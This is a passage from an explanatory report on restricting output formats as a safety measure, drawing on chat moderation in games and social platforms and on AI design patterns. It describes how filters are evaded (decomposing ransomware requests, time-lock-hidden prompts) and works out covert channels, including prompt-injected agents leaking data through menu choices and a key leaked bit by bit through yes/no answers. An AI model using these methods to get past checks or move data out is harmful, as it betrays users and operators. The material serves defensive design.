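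Their other argument is that a user can ask for several harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. The paper's example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, whose individual functions can look like ordinary programming. The user must know how to put the parts together, so this helps skilled attackers more than beginners. But a filter that judges each conversation separately can't prevent it without also blocking the legitimate parts. Developers have started to look for patterns across requests instead. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in November on a public test of such a tool for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep. Glukhov and colleagues suggest, among other things, pre-approved templates, which avoid the need to judge meaning.

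*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different result, using time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic message that the sender can create quickly but that nobody can open without a fairly large, fixed amount of computation. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can open it and obey. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or efficiently distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

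This proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers commonly assume but have not proved, and that the filter is much weaker than the model. The theorem shows that some model is vulnerable in this way, but it doesn't show that any model on sale is. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived manner. They defend the assumption of a weaker filter by arguing that an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use that filter in place of the model. Self-assessment is a partial exception because the model acts as its own filter and has already processed the prompt, but whatever corrupts its answer might also corrupt its assessment.

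Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for replies, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For every model, there is another that gives harmful replies that no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. The replies are harmful by a standard that neither the model nor the filter has access to. Their example is a business plan whose recommendations quietly exclude certain customers, where the damage might become apparent only after someone follows the plan.

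They conclude that filters which see only a model's inputs and outputs can't make it safe. That conclusion doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity, but the probe doesn't guarantee safety either. Glukhov and colleagues set such methods aside because they consider internal signals at best an imperfect stand-in for what a text means.

The main reply to both papers is that a worst-case theorem shows that an attack exists, but not how many of a service's 1,000 harmful messages use one or how long an attacker would need to find it. People who type insults into a shop's chatbot don't encrypt them, and most attackers have limited time, money and skill. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical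 curiosity. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but it gives no reason to expect a particular filter to do badly against ordinary users. An operator can find out how well the filter does against them only by measuring.

### When a filter is enough

A filter is probably enough if misuse is occasional, the operator can tolerate individual failures, and the harm is visible in a single message. The furniture shop's chatbot meets all three conditions. Few customers want to make it swear, a rude reply causes some embarrassment, and a reviewer can recognise one from the message alone. At the invented rates used earlier, the shop would have about 50 rude replies per million messages, and could decide whether that was acceptable.

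A filter that catches most messages can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts, and about a 95% chance after 60. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this, while a company that suspends accounts after a few flags can make success much harder. In either case, the operator should estimate the chance that a determined person eventually succeeds, because the catch rate per message will look far more reassuring.

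The second condition fails when one miss could do severe or irreversible damage, such as emptying a bank account or leaking medical records. In that case, the operator should multiply the expected number of misses by the harm each would do. A business may barely be affected by fifty missed insults but would close if it leaked fifty patient files. If the damage depends on a feature the service doesn't need, restricting that feature is safer than waiting for a better filter.

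The third fails for emotional dependence, requests split across conversations, and an ordinary email sent to the wrong person, although a system that also considers the user's history or the recipient may catch some of these.

The operator of a general assistant has to rely on a filter to catch dangerous technical questions, even though some attackers are persistent and one success might be catastrophic. The operator should set the filter cautiously and add other measures, such as monitoring across conversations and checks on who gets access to the most capable model.

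## Preset phrases, disabled chat and sharing limits on games and social platforms

In 1996 Disney was planning HercWorld, an online world for children based on its film *Hercules*, and consulted a company that had built such worlds before. Randy Farmer, one of the company's founders, recalls on the blog Habitat Chronicles that the consultants already thought text filters were no good for this purpose. When they asked how Disney would decide whether a message was a problem, its standard was that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". A filter that misses a few messages can be acceptable to an operator who only has to keep complaints low, but under Disney's standard a single innuendo was a failure even if the child didn't understand it. The consultants therefore advised leaving chat out. The alternative was human moderation at an exorbitant cost.

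### From the sentence builder to SpeedChat

Someone at Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a small vocabulary of safe words. The project manager had already tried this on KA-Worlds, an earlier project for children in hospital. Its developers spent several weeks on drop-down menus that offered only basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as animals and cars. The first 14-year-old boy to try the menus made an obscene sentence using a giraffe and a fluffy white bunny within minutes.

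The developers had checked every word, but they could hardly have checked every sentence those words could form. A builder with five menus of twenty words each can produce 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sentences. Reading them all at one per second would take 37 days without a break, so checking them beforehand is impractical, unlike checking the furniture shop's twenty answers.

HercWorld never opened. Disney later built a small chat world for Zoog Disney, its television programming for pre-teens, where children chose from dozens of complete sentences about the activities on offer. It ran for about six months, and Farmer doubts that it was ever very popular.

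The idea returned in 2002 as SpeedChat, in the online game Toontown. A player picks a subject and then a sentence from a submenu, and the game fills in details such as the items the player is looking for. In *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million*, the game's developers Mine, Shochet and Hughston (2003) admit they had feared the menus would be too restrictive, but report that most users' feedback was positive. The menus spared newcomers the usual gaming jargon, helped children who couldn't type well, and seemed to make shy players more willing to talk. The developers were judging their own product and give no figures, and children who hated the menus may have left. Still, their account suggests that a restriction can burden honest users fairly little if the menu fits what they are doing.

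The same developers had tried to filter the names players gave their characters, but found in testing that no automatic filter worked well enough. They instead built a generator that offers several million combinations, such as "Good ol' Barney Fizzlehoffer". Players could still type their own names, but staff had to approve them. The generator has about as many outputs as the imaginary sentence builder, yet the developers describe its names as appropriate. My best explanation is that a name contains no verb, so it can't describe anyone doing anything to anyone.

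### How players got round SpeedChat

Toontown also offered typed chat to players who knew each other. A player obtained a password in the game and gave it to a friend by phone, by email or in the playground. Mine and colleagues wrote that players had no way to swap passwords inside the game. Each password worked only once and expired after 48 hours, and the game limited how many friends a player could add this way.

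Soon after the launch, Disney gave each player a house, with furniture to arrange and the option of inviting visitors. Players began arranging the furniture into letters and digits so that a visitor could copy down a password. Farmer had predicted something like this in 1996. When a designer said that children in HercWorld would be able to push blocks and columns around, Farmer pointed out that they would spell out swear words and phone numbers. Schneier (2007) writes in *Ubiquity of Communication* that Toontown players also passed codes using gestures and the preset sentences.

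Strangers who had exchanged a password could type freely, but this was not a complete failure because Toontown still filtered and logged what they typed.

KA-Worlds and Toontown failed for different reasons. In KA-Worlds' sentence builder, the reader supplied the obscene meaning without any agreed code, so the joke would have worked even on a child who wanted no part in it. Offering only complete sentences makes this much harder but doesn't prevent it, because "Well done!" is an insult after an obvious mistake. In Toontown, two players both wanted to get information through, and a later feature gave them a residual channel even though SpeedChat had not changed. An operator can look for unwanted meanings by having inventive teenagers test the menu. To find residual channels, developers have to check whether each new feature lets one user change something that another user can see.

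According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Mattel ran an online world for girls in which two players could chat freely only after one had plugged the other's doll-shaped music player into her computer. Requiring a physical object would avoid the furniture problem, because players can't pass it on by spelling out a code with the furniture in a virtual house.

### How much a menu can carry

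Players could in principle have passed a phone number using only the menu. With 64 sentences to choose from, each message carries up to 6 bits, so a ten-digit number (about 33 bits) fits into six messages.

This is an upper limit on what the sentences can carry, and real players would do worse. To reach it, both players need a codebook that turns phone numbers into sequences of sentences, all 64 sentences have to be available every time, and neither player can make a mistake. A simpler code would use ten of the sentences for the ten digits. Each message would then carry only log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, so the number would take ten messages. The players would still have to agree which sentence stands for which digit, and strangers who have just met won't have done so unless they have read the same website. Furniture probably appealed to players because anyone can read a 4 made of picture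 frames without a codebook.

The calculation also covers only the choice of sentence. Players can add information through gestures, movement or the timing of their messages, so they can communicate more than the menu alone allows.

### Switching off chat between opponents

Most competitive games have the more ordinary problem of players insulting each other. Riot Games, the maker of the team game League of Legends, had researchers classify what players wrote in thousands of games a day. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports that about 1% of players were consistently abusive but produced only about 5% of the abuse. Most of the rest came from ordinary players having a bad day. Banning every persistent offender would therefore have left about 95% of the abuse, which is a good argument for a measure that applies to everyone.

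Riot made chat with the opposing team optional and switched it off by default. Negative chat fell by 32.7% within a week, according to Spectrum Labs, a moderation company that summarised a conference talk by Riot. Game Developer, a trade publication, also describes a significant decrease. A week is a short period, and part of the drop may have been a reaction to the change itself. But the restriction put little burden on honest users, since anyone who wanted to talk to opponents could turn the chat back on.

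Sources disagree about whether Riot kept this default. When Riot announced a stricter measure in 2021, Game Developer reported that cross-team chat had been opt-in for years, but Kotaku Australia reported that it was on by default. If Game Developer is right, a default that players can change was not enough in the long run. If chat was in fact on by default, Riot had given up a measure that seemed to work.

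The stricter measure removed cross-team chat from public matches. Riot Games acknowledged in *Disabling /All Chat* (2021) that players would lose friendly banter and the chance to compliment an opponent, but judged that the negative exchanges outweighed these. It kept chat within a team, where abuse also occurs, because teammates need it to coordinate. Chat can thus be worth keeping between teammates even if it causes as much harm there as it does between opponents.

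Riot also left emotes on, so opponents could still taunt each other with a well-timed cheerful animation. Riot did not say in its announcement how often players use emotes or preset phrases sarcastically. Sarcasm is hard to count because the same "Nice!" may be sincere or mocking.

Riot then cut the trial back. Sacco, in *All-chat is being removed from League of Legends to ‘address verbal abuse’*, reported that it would run for two game updates, only in the regions where players had been most receptive. Choosing those regions annoyed fewer customers but made the trial less informative, because players who already like an idea will probably rate it more highly than others.

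Riot had earlier restricted chat only for players it was punishing. In a statement that League of Balkan reposted as *Restricted Chat Experiment Results* (2013), Riot reported that combining chat limits with temporary bans reduced the number of players who returned to its disciplinary system, the Tribunal, within a month by 15%. This approach leaves everyone else's chat unrestricted, but it takes effect only after the first victims have read the abuse.

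### Age checks for chat on Roblox

Roblox, a platform where children and adults play games made by other users, provides a much larger and more recent test. Since January 2026 its users have had to pass an age check before they can chat, either with a facial scan that estimates their age or with an identity document. The result determines whom they can talk to. Roblox described the rules for text chat inside games to Ofcom, the British communications regulator:

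| Age according to the check | Chat at first | Can chat with, apart from trusted friends |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Off, but a parent can turn it on | Under 13 |
| 9–12 | On | Under 16 |
| 13–15 | On | 9–17 |
| 16–17 | On | 13–24 |
| 18 and over | On | 16 and over |

These rules restrict contact, so they work the same way whatever users write. They still let a 24-year-old talk to a 16-year-old, and they depend on the age being right. In laboratory tests, the estimates for people under 18 were off by 1.4 years on average. The 13–15 band is three years wide. If ages were spread evenly across it and errors were equally likely at every age, the scan alone would put up to 1.4 / 3, or about 47%, of its members in the wrong band. Many of these errors would make little difference, because users in neighbouring bands can mostly talk to the same people. Large errors are more serious, and Engadget's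 *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* describes a 23-year-old who was classified as 16 or 17, and children who passed as adults using very simple disguises.

An adult may be able to buy a verified account instead of fooling the scan. FlowingData (2026) quotes a WIRED finding that people were selling accounts verified as belonging to children, some as young as nine, for as little as $4. Roblox tries to counter this by demanding another check when it finds behaviour that doesn't fit the verified age. That raises the cost of a bypass above $4, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

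Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reported that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed an age check after a month. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) put the figure at 64% by the end of September, and at over 80% among those aged 13 to 17. Low uptake also limits people who have passed the check, because both people in a chat must have passed it. If users met at random, only 20% of pairs (0.45²) could have chatted after the first month, and 41% by the end of September. The age bands reduce these shares further. One developer's graph showed the share of players using chat falling from about 90% to 36.5%, and others complained that their games felt deserted.

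The loss of conversation also affected the business. Roblox (2026) told investors that less communication had weakened word of mouth. The company cut its forecast of user spending in 2026 from about $8.4 billion to about $7.5 billion (midpoints of the ranges reported by Quartz, 2026). *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (Takahashi, 2026) reports 138 million daily users in the third quarter, up from 123 million in the second but down from 152 million a year earlier. The age checks can't account for all of the decline, because Roblox had two enormous hits in 2025 that were hard to repeat, and its managers also blame their own recommendation system.

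Roblox has much less to report about safety. It told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks. *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reported that in August Australia's online safety regulator found that adults could still contact children on the platform. In the same month, two US senators, Hawley and Durbin (2026), asked Roblox why its age checks did not apply to chat functions that developers build into their own games. Like Toontown's furniture, these functions leave users another way to communicate, but outside developers create them and Roblox may not know about each one. The senators also cite 65,381 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that Roblox made in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. That figure predates the worldwide checks, and reports can also rise because detection improves, so even a fall in 2026 would need careful interpretation.

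Roblox has turned chat off for everyone in the United Arab Emirates. Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that the platform can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. Switching off chat works equally well in every language, so an operator can use it where no adequate filter exists yet. But players in the Emirates who would have chatted in English also lose chat.

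Roblox has also told investors that it plans to add preset messages so that all users can coordinate their play. These would let users who have not completed an age check communicate with the players around them, but people could also use them for sarcasm and private codes, as they did with SpeedChat.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so the company can't run an ordinary content filter on its servers. When rumours about child abductors led to lynchings in India, it had to slow the rumours without knowing which messages contained them. In July 2018 it began testing a limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, set at 20 worldwide and five in India (Fortune, 2018). After a six-month trial, it applied the limit of five everywhere. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time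 for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. After the 2020 change, a spokesperson said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to 9to5Google (2020). These are large reductions in forwarding, but they don't show how much misinformation fell. A limit on highly forwarded messages will almost automatically reduce their number, whether their content is true or false. Gadgets 360 also pointed out that users could still copy the text and paste it into as many chats as they liked. If some people did, the 70% figure overstates the fall in what recipients saw.

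Melo, Vieira and colleagues independently studied the five-chat limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They gathered images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They then used a model from epidemiology to simulate how a message would spread through this network. A user is "susceptible" before seeing the message, "exposed" after it appears in one of the user's groups, and "infected" after forwarding it. Each simulation begins with one infected user, who can forward the message to at most five, 20 or 256 groups. Everyone in those groups is then exposed and may forward it, with a probability that depends on how viral the message is.

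A sharing limit of five delayed the spread by a factor of up to about 100 compared with a limit of 256, but highly viral messages still reached the whole network. A delay can be useful because people may lose interest in a message before it has gone far, and 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days. In India, however, two days could be enough for a message to reach half the users in the public groups.

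A simplified calculation shows why the limit works better against some messages than others. If each forward to a group reaches 50 new people and 1% of them pass the message on, each group produces 0.5 new forwarders on average. With a limit of 20 groups, each forwarder could create ten more, and with a limit of five, 2.5, so the message could still spread. With a limit of one, each forwarder would create only 0.5 more, and the message would die out. But if 10% of people pass the message on, as is more likely with the most alarming rumours, even a single group produces five new forwarders and the message keeps spreading.

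Melo and colleagues could observe only public groups, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. They also wrote before the company introduced the one-chat limit. Their model is a better guide to the possible effects of the five-chat limit than to its actual effects.

WhatsApp's forwarding limit makes honest users do more work. The company acknowledged that people forward useful information, jokes and prayers, and that some had used the app to organise public support for health workers during the pandemic. They could still do all of this, since the limit applies to each forward and users can forward a message again. Each person probably lost a few minutes, which is small compared with losing a chat function altogether.

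### Comments on videos of children

Over about a week in February 2019, YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos featuring children. Geek News Central's *YouTube Turns Off Comments on Videos of Children* (2019) reports that companies including Disney and Nestlé had paused their advertising over predatory comments. YouTube was already deleting hundreds of millions of comments that broke its rules, and its newest classifier caught twice as many as before, but the company evidently did not consider this filtering enough.

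The restriction still relies on a classifier, but the classifier now judges whether each video features children instead of judging each comment. People who write predatory comments can reword them to get past a filter, but they can't change who appears in somebody else's video. A mistake now affects all the comments on a video. If the classifier misses a video that features children, its comments stay open, and if it wrongly selects a video, an adult creator can't exchange comments with viewers there.

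Losing comments hurt families and other creators, although YouTube says that the vast majority of videos featuring minors break no rules. Tubefilter reports that one family channel with 220,000 subscribers lost its comments. A few creators could keep them if they moderated actively and showed a low risk of predatory behaviour. In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, YouTube acknowledged complaints that it had taken away a valuable way to reach and build an audience.

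YouTube's figures cover how many videos lost comments and how many comments the classifier removed, but they don't show whether fewer children came to harm. Disabling comments also didn't stop anyone from finding the videos, which is presumably why YouTube also limited recommendations of videos that showed children in risky situations and barred younger children from livestreaming without an adult.

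### Where these measures fit in moderation

In *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann divides the tools for governing an online community into excluding people, pricing participation, organising content and setting norms. Content filters mostly organise content, by deleting or hiding what people have written. Format restrictions span more of these categories. Roblox's age check excludes people from a conversation, while WhatsApp's forwarding limit works like pricing because it makes mass forwarding take more effort. SpeedChat organises content by limiting in advance what anyone can write.

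Grimmelmann also distinguishes moderation that acts before a harmful contribution from moderation that responds to it afterwards. Most of these restrictions act beforehand, so nobody has to read the abuse first, but they can't take account of circumstances. League of Legends players who wanted to compliment an opponent lost chat along with those who wanted to insult one. These restrictions may also weaken norms, because people learn what a community accepts partly by seeing others thanked or told off, which is hard to do where nobody can talk. Riot's chat limits for punished players came closer to setting a norm, because players could connect the restriction with what they had done.

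### Differences between people and AI systems

The Roblox figures probably overstate how much a similar restriction would hurt an AI product. Chat between people becomes less useful to everyone when some of them can't take part, but an assistant is about as useful to one customer whether or not others have access. Riot's results may not transfer either. Game Developer reports that Riot's researchers suspected that abuse spread from one player to the next, so each insult they prevented might have prevented others. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other players for abuse to spread to.

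Toontown's codes worked only when two people both wanted to communicate. A customer using a chatbot with a fixed list of answers normally has no such partner. An outsider can gain one by using prompt injection to make an AI agent send out private data, and the agent can send coded messages far faster than a child with a picture frame. A thousand choices from a menu of 64 carry up to 6,000 bits, enough for about 750 characters of ordinary computer text, and an agent could make them in minutes if nothing limits its rate. An operator who copies SpeedChat for an agent should therefore limit the number of choices as well as the menu.

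Age checks carry over most directly to chatbots. A face scan estimates a user's age, and it will make the same errors whether the user wants to talk to a chatbot or another player.

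## Fixed answers, templates and disabled media features in AI products

An AI product can have its own version of SpeedChat, in which the model only chooses among sentences that people wrote beforehand. Most products need more than that, and developers can loosen the restriction in steps:

| What the system may return | What the operator can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers only | Staff have read every possible reply | The wrong answer for the question |
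| Passages from a trusted document | Every displayed sentence is in the document | A misleading selection, or a missing warning |
| Templates with typed blanks | The fixed wording, and the type of value in each blank | Wrong values, or harmful text in a loosely typed blank |
| Output that fits a schema | The structure of the reply | Wrong values, and anything at all in a free-text field |
| Free text on a limited topic | Nothing strictly | Whatever the topic classifier misses |

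A schema describes which fields a reply must have and what kind of value goes in each. The order in the table is approximate, because a schema whose only field is "yes or no" is stricter than a template with a blank for arbitrary text. The last row is the topic classifier from the furniture shop, which is in practice a content filter.

### A shop chatbot that only selects actions

The action-selector pattern is the strictest of the agent designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes to the customer without passing back through the model.

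Suppose a customer of the furniture shop writes, "The sofa came with a broken leg and I want my money back." The system converts this message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of each request on the allowlist. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. If "start a return" scores highest and its score is above a threshold, the system opens a return for that customer's order. If no request scores above the threshold, the system refuses or, in a better design, transfers the customer to a member of staff.

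Because results never go back to the model, instructions hidden in a product description or a delivery note can't influence it. The customer's own message can still make the system choose the wrong action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that every request on the allowlist is safe to carry out, but the services in their shop example include cancelling orders, which a customer who only asked about a delivery date would not want. The shop should therefore ask for confirmation before any action that is hard to undo. It also has to limit every action to the logged-in customer's account, or someone might talk the chatbot into returning another person's order.

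An action selector's replies are stiff, so the shop may want the model to turn a raw order record into a friendly sentence. The customer's message can then influence the text again. Even a customer who means no harm can send a malicious prompt, because an attacker can trick people into pasting in one that makes the chatbot fetch their data and put it into a link. The context-minimization pattern prevents this by deleting the customer's message before the model writes the reply, as in the car dealer example.

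How well this works depends on what remains after the deletion. In another of the case studies, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, passes the summary to a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. The model reads the patient's words to write the summary, so even if the system then deletes those words, the summary could still contain an instruction from them, perhaps in characters that the doctor can't see. The developers could delete the summary as well, but then the explanation couldn't respond to anything the patient said. They could instead restrict the summary to fields without open-ended text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. Such a format can record that a cough has lasted ten days, but it has no place for a remark like "it only hurts when I'm at work".

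Even a short text field may leave room for an attack. One design lets a programming assistant read outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed the paper on his blog, wondered whether a creative attacker could fit a harmful instruction into such a name. Thirty characters chosen from lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry up to 156 bits of information, about 36 times as much as a choice among the shop's twenty answers.

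### A leaflet chatbot that only quotes

A chatbot that answers questions about a medicine has less room for error than a furniture shop's. Depending on the country, the law may forbid it to name competing products or to say anything that isn't in the official leaflet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even telling a patient to ask a doctor could be a problem, because this is medical advice that the leaflet may not contain. If the leaflet mentions a slight chance of nausea, answering "No" when a patient asks whether the medicine causes nausea is also unacceptable. Citing sources makes errors easier to spot, but the model still writes its own text and can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it.

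In the context-minimization version, the model only finds the relevant parts of the leaflet, and the software displays them. A simple way to build this is to number the paragraphs and let the model return only the numbers of the relevant ones. A user then can't get the chatbot to invent a dose or disparage a rival drug, because every word on the screen comes from the leaflet.

But the model may not select every passage that matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a user could persuade it to leave out contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient must not take the drug. A user who does this mostly endangers themselves, so accidental omissions are probably the larger problem. A patient might ask about "water tablets" when the leaflet says "diuretics", and the model might miss the connection and select only the paragraph on dosage. Every displayed sentence would be true, so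 a filter for false or forbidden statements would not block the reply.

An operator can reduce this risk by having the software print the contraindications with every answer, so that the warnings don't depend on what the model selects. This makes the replies longer, and some patients will skip the warnings.

In a friendlier variant, a model summarises the selected passages without seeing the question. This keeps the user's instructions away from the summary, but the operator can no longer guarantee the wording, and a poor summary could omit a "slight chance of nausea".

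### Templates and lookup tables

Glukhov and colleagues propose templates as a compromise between fixed answers and free text. A template is a fixed text with blanks, such as "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]." A model classifies the user's request as one of the templates, and ordinary software can fill in the blanks. Templates can also replace untrusted text. A stranger's email becomes "[Sender] requests [Document] by [Date]", so the model that decides what to do next doesn't have to read the stranger's wording. To find useful templates, developers could group large numbers of past requests by similarity and vet a typical example from each group.

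The protection a template gives depends on what its blanks accept. A date within the next year has 365 possible values, or about 8.5 bits, whereas a subject line that accepts any text can carry an instruction as easily as the original email could. Glukhov and colleagues would therefore keep the original content in a separate memory, where software can use it without showing it to the model that makes the decisions. If another model has to read the blanks, they would restrict each one to permitted values.

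If the inputs are templates too, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, then the operator can run every input once and store the results in a lookup table. Users would get their answers from the table, so they couldn't manipulate the model, and staff could check every entry in advance.

Checking every answer is feasible for single questions, but a user can ask several and combine the answers. A system with 50 possible questions has only 50 answers to check, but 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible sequences of five questions. Checking one sequence per second would take about ten years. If each question also had a blank for one of 1,000 products, there would be 50,000 possible inputs and 2.5 billion sequences of two. Glukhov and colleagues accept that checking all combinations could require unreasonable resources, and that a lookup table would be far less useful than a language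 model. An operator may not need to check every combination if each question gets the same answer regardless of what came before and no set of answers could add up to something harmful. The second condition probably holds for a shop's return policies, but is much less certain for chemistry.

By the capacity formula, each answer carries one bit even when only two answers are permitted, so the number of questions matters as well as the number of permitted answers. Suppose an operator has left a 128-bit access key where the model can read it. An attacker instructs the model to answer "Yes" if the first bit is 1 and "No" if it is 0, then asks about the second bit, and so on. At one answer a second, the attacker has the key in just over two minutes. With a limit of 20 answers a day, it takes 128 / 20 = 6.4 days. If the model could choose among twenty answers, the attacker would need only 30 questions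 and would finish on the second day under the same limit.

The limit is more useful if the operator also replaces the key every day. The attacker then learns at most 20 bits of each key, which leaves 2¹⁰⁸ possibilities to try. But a limit per account does little against someone with seven accounts, who can ask 140 questions in a day. Keeping the key away from the model would solve the problem more simply.

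### Valid replies with wrong contents

Developers mostly use schemas for reasons that have little to do with safety. A program can't easily use a reply in free prose, so developers ask the model for JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a strict setting that makes the model's output always match the developer's schema. Such settings rely on constrained decoding, in which software rules out any token that would break the schema before the model writes the next one. If a field calls for a whole number, the model can't write "about half an hour" in it.

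A model restricted to a fixed format can still fill in the wrong value. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model to arrange a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, person and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar would have accepted it. Such errors are common. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

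A free-text field can hold an insult or a leaked password without breaking the schema. A schema therefore does little for safety unless its fields are limited to, for example, choices from a list or numbers within a range. Developers also can't enforce every schema they might want. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the strict modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the schema language. With a 369-field schema for company filings, none produced a valid result.

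### What restricted output costs in accuracy

Restricting what a model may write could also make it worse at working out the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two similar formats on several models of the time. The models reasoned worse in these formats but often classified as well or better, perhaps because a short list of permitted answers makes errors less likely.

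Some of the losses had mundane causes. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any working. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school maths fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but its JSON had a 60% parsing error rate on that task in the same study, so broken formatting probably explains much of the fall.

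In *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from a company that makes software for structured output, Kurt objected that the study used different prompts for the two conditions. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt found that with better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structure on all three disputed tasks (78% with structure against 77% without, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the largest gain was six questions out of 150. After reading both sides, Castillo ran independent tests for *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*. Structured output lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks, and the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

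These models are now obsolete, but the dispute showed that researchers needed to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick did this in *The Format Tax* (2026) for six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format, and in the other three it appeared only when the format was enforced. Three of the four commercial models they tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

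*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why enforcing a schema should be harmless under certain conditions. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and would give the correct answer with probability p. At each token of that answer, the tokens the schema permits have some combined share of the probability. Let Z be the product of these shares. Enforcement changes the probability of the correct answer to p / Z, which is at least p because Z can't be more than 1. For example, if the model would be right 60% of the time but would start 20% of its answers with a forbidden token, and the schema rules out nothing else along the way, the probability rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. In the paper's experiments, the most consistent gains came from schemas that also included knowledge of the task, such as requiring exactly four letters.

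The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If none of the furniture shop's twenty answers fits a question, the chatbot will get that question wrong every time, however good the model is.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which favours enforcement. Their proof also holds the reasoning fixed. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but one model's accuracy on competition maths fell by 6.6%. An operator should therefore compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the model it plans to use.

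How much a required format lowers a model's accuracy also depends on how hard the task is for that model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models difficult maths problems and asked for a detailed JSON reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its replies hit the length limit. Haiku scored 80.7% with equally detailed instructions but no required format, so the length of the prompt explains only a small part of the drop. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on harder competition problems, but that is only seven answers out of 133.

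Fan's most relevant result for anyone building an action selector is that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 60% to 10% when it could reply only with a function call, the format that software uses to trigger an action. The model had stopped writing out its reasoning before answering. Ray found a similar problem with a small model on an easier task. The model got 91.5% of calendar entries right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48% when the decoder enforced the same schema.

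Most of this loss is avoidable if the operator restricts only the final answer. In Fan's tests, letting Haiku reason in prose before writing the JSON raised its accuracy from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% for prose alone. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second step. Results were significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in two, though the method used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had earlier avoided the second step by letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only after it produced a trigger token.

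This arrangement preserves the safety benefit as long as the reasoning stays hidden. The shop's model can reason about the broken sofa leg at any length, and the software discards everything except the selected action. A customer's instruction may corrupt the reasoning, but at worst the model selects the wrong item from the list. If the shop displays the reasoning, or passes it to another model that has tools, the instruction can again affect more than that selection.

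Results on hard maths problems probably also overstate how much performance a shop would lose, because matching a complaint to one of twenty actions is closer to the classification tasks, where Tam and colleagues often found no loss.

### Preset voices and limits on image editing

Operators can restrict sound and images as well as text. When OpenAI released a voice mode based on GPT-4o in 2024, the model could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, which would have been useful for fraud. OpenAI let users choose only from a few preset voices recorded with actors.

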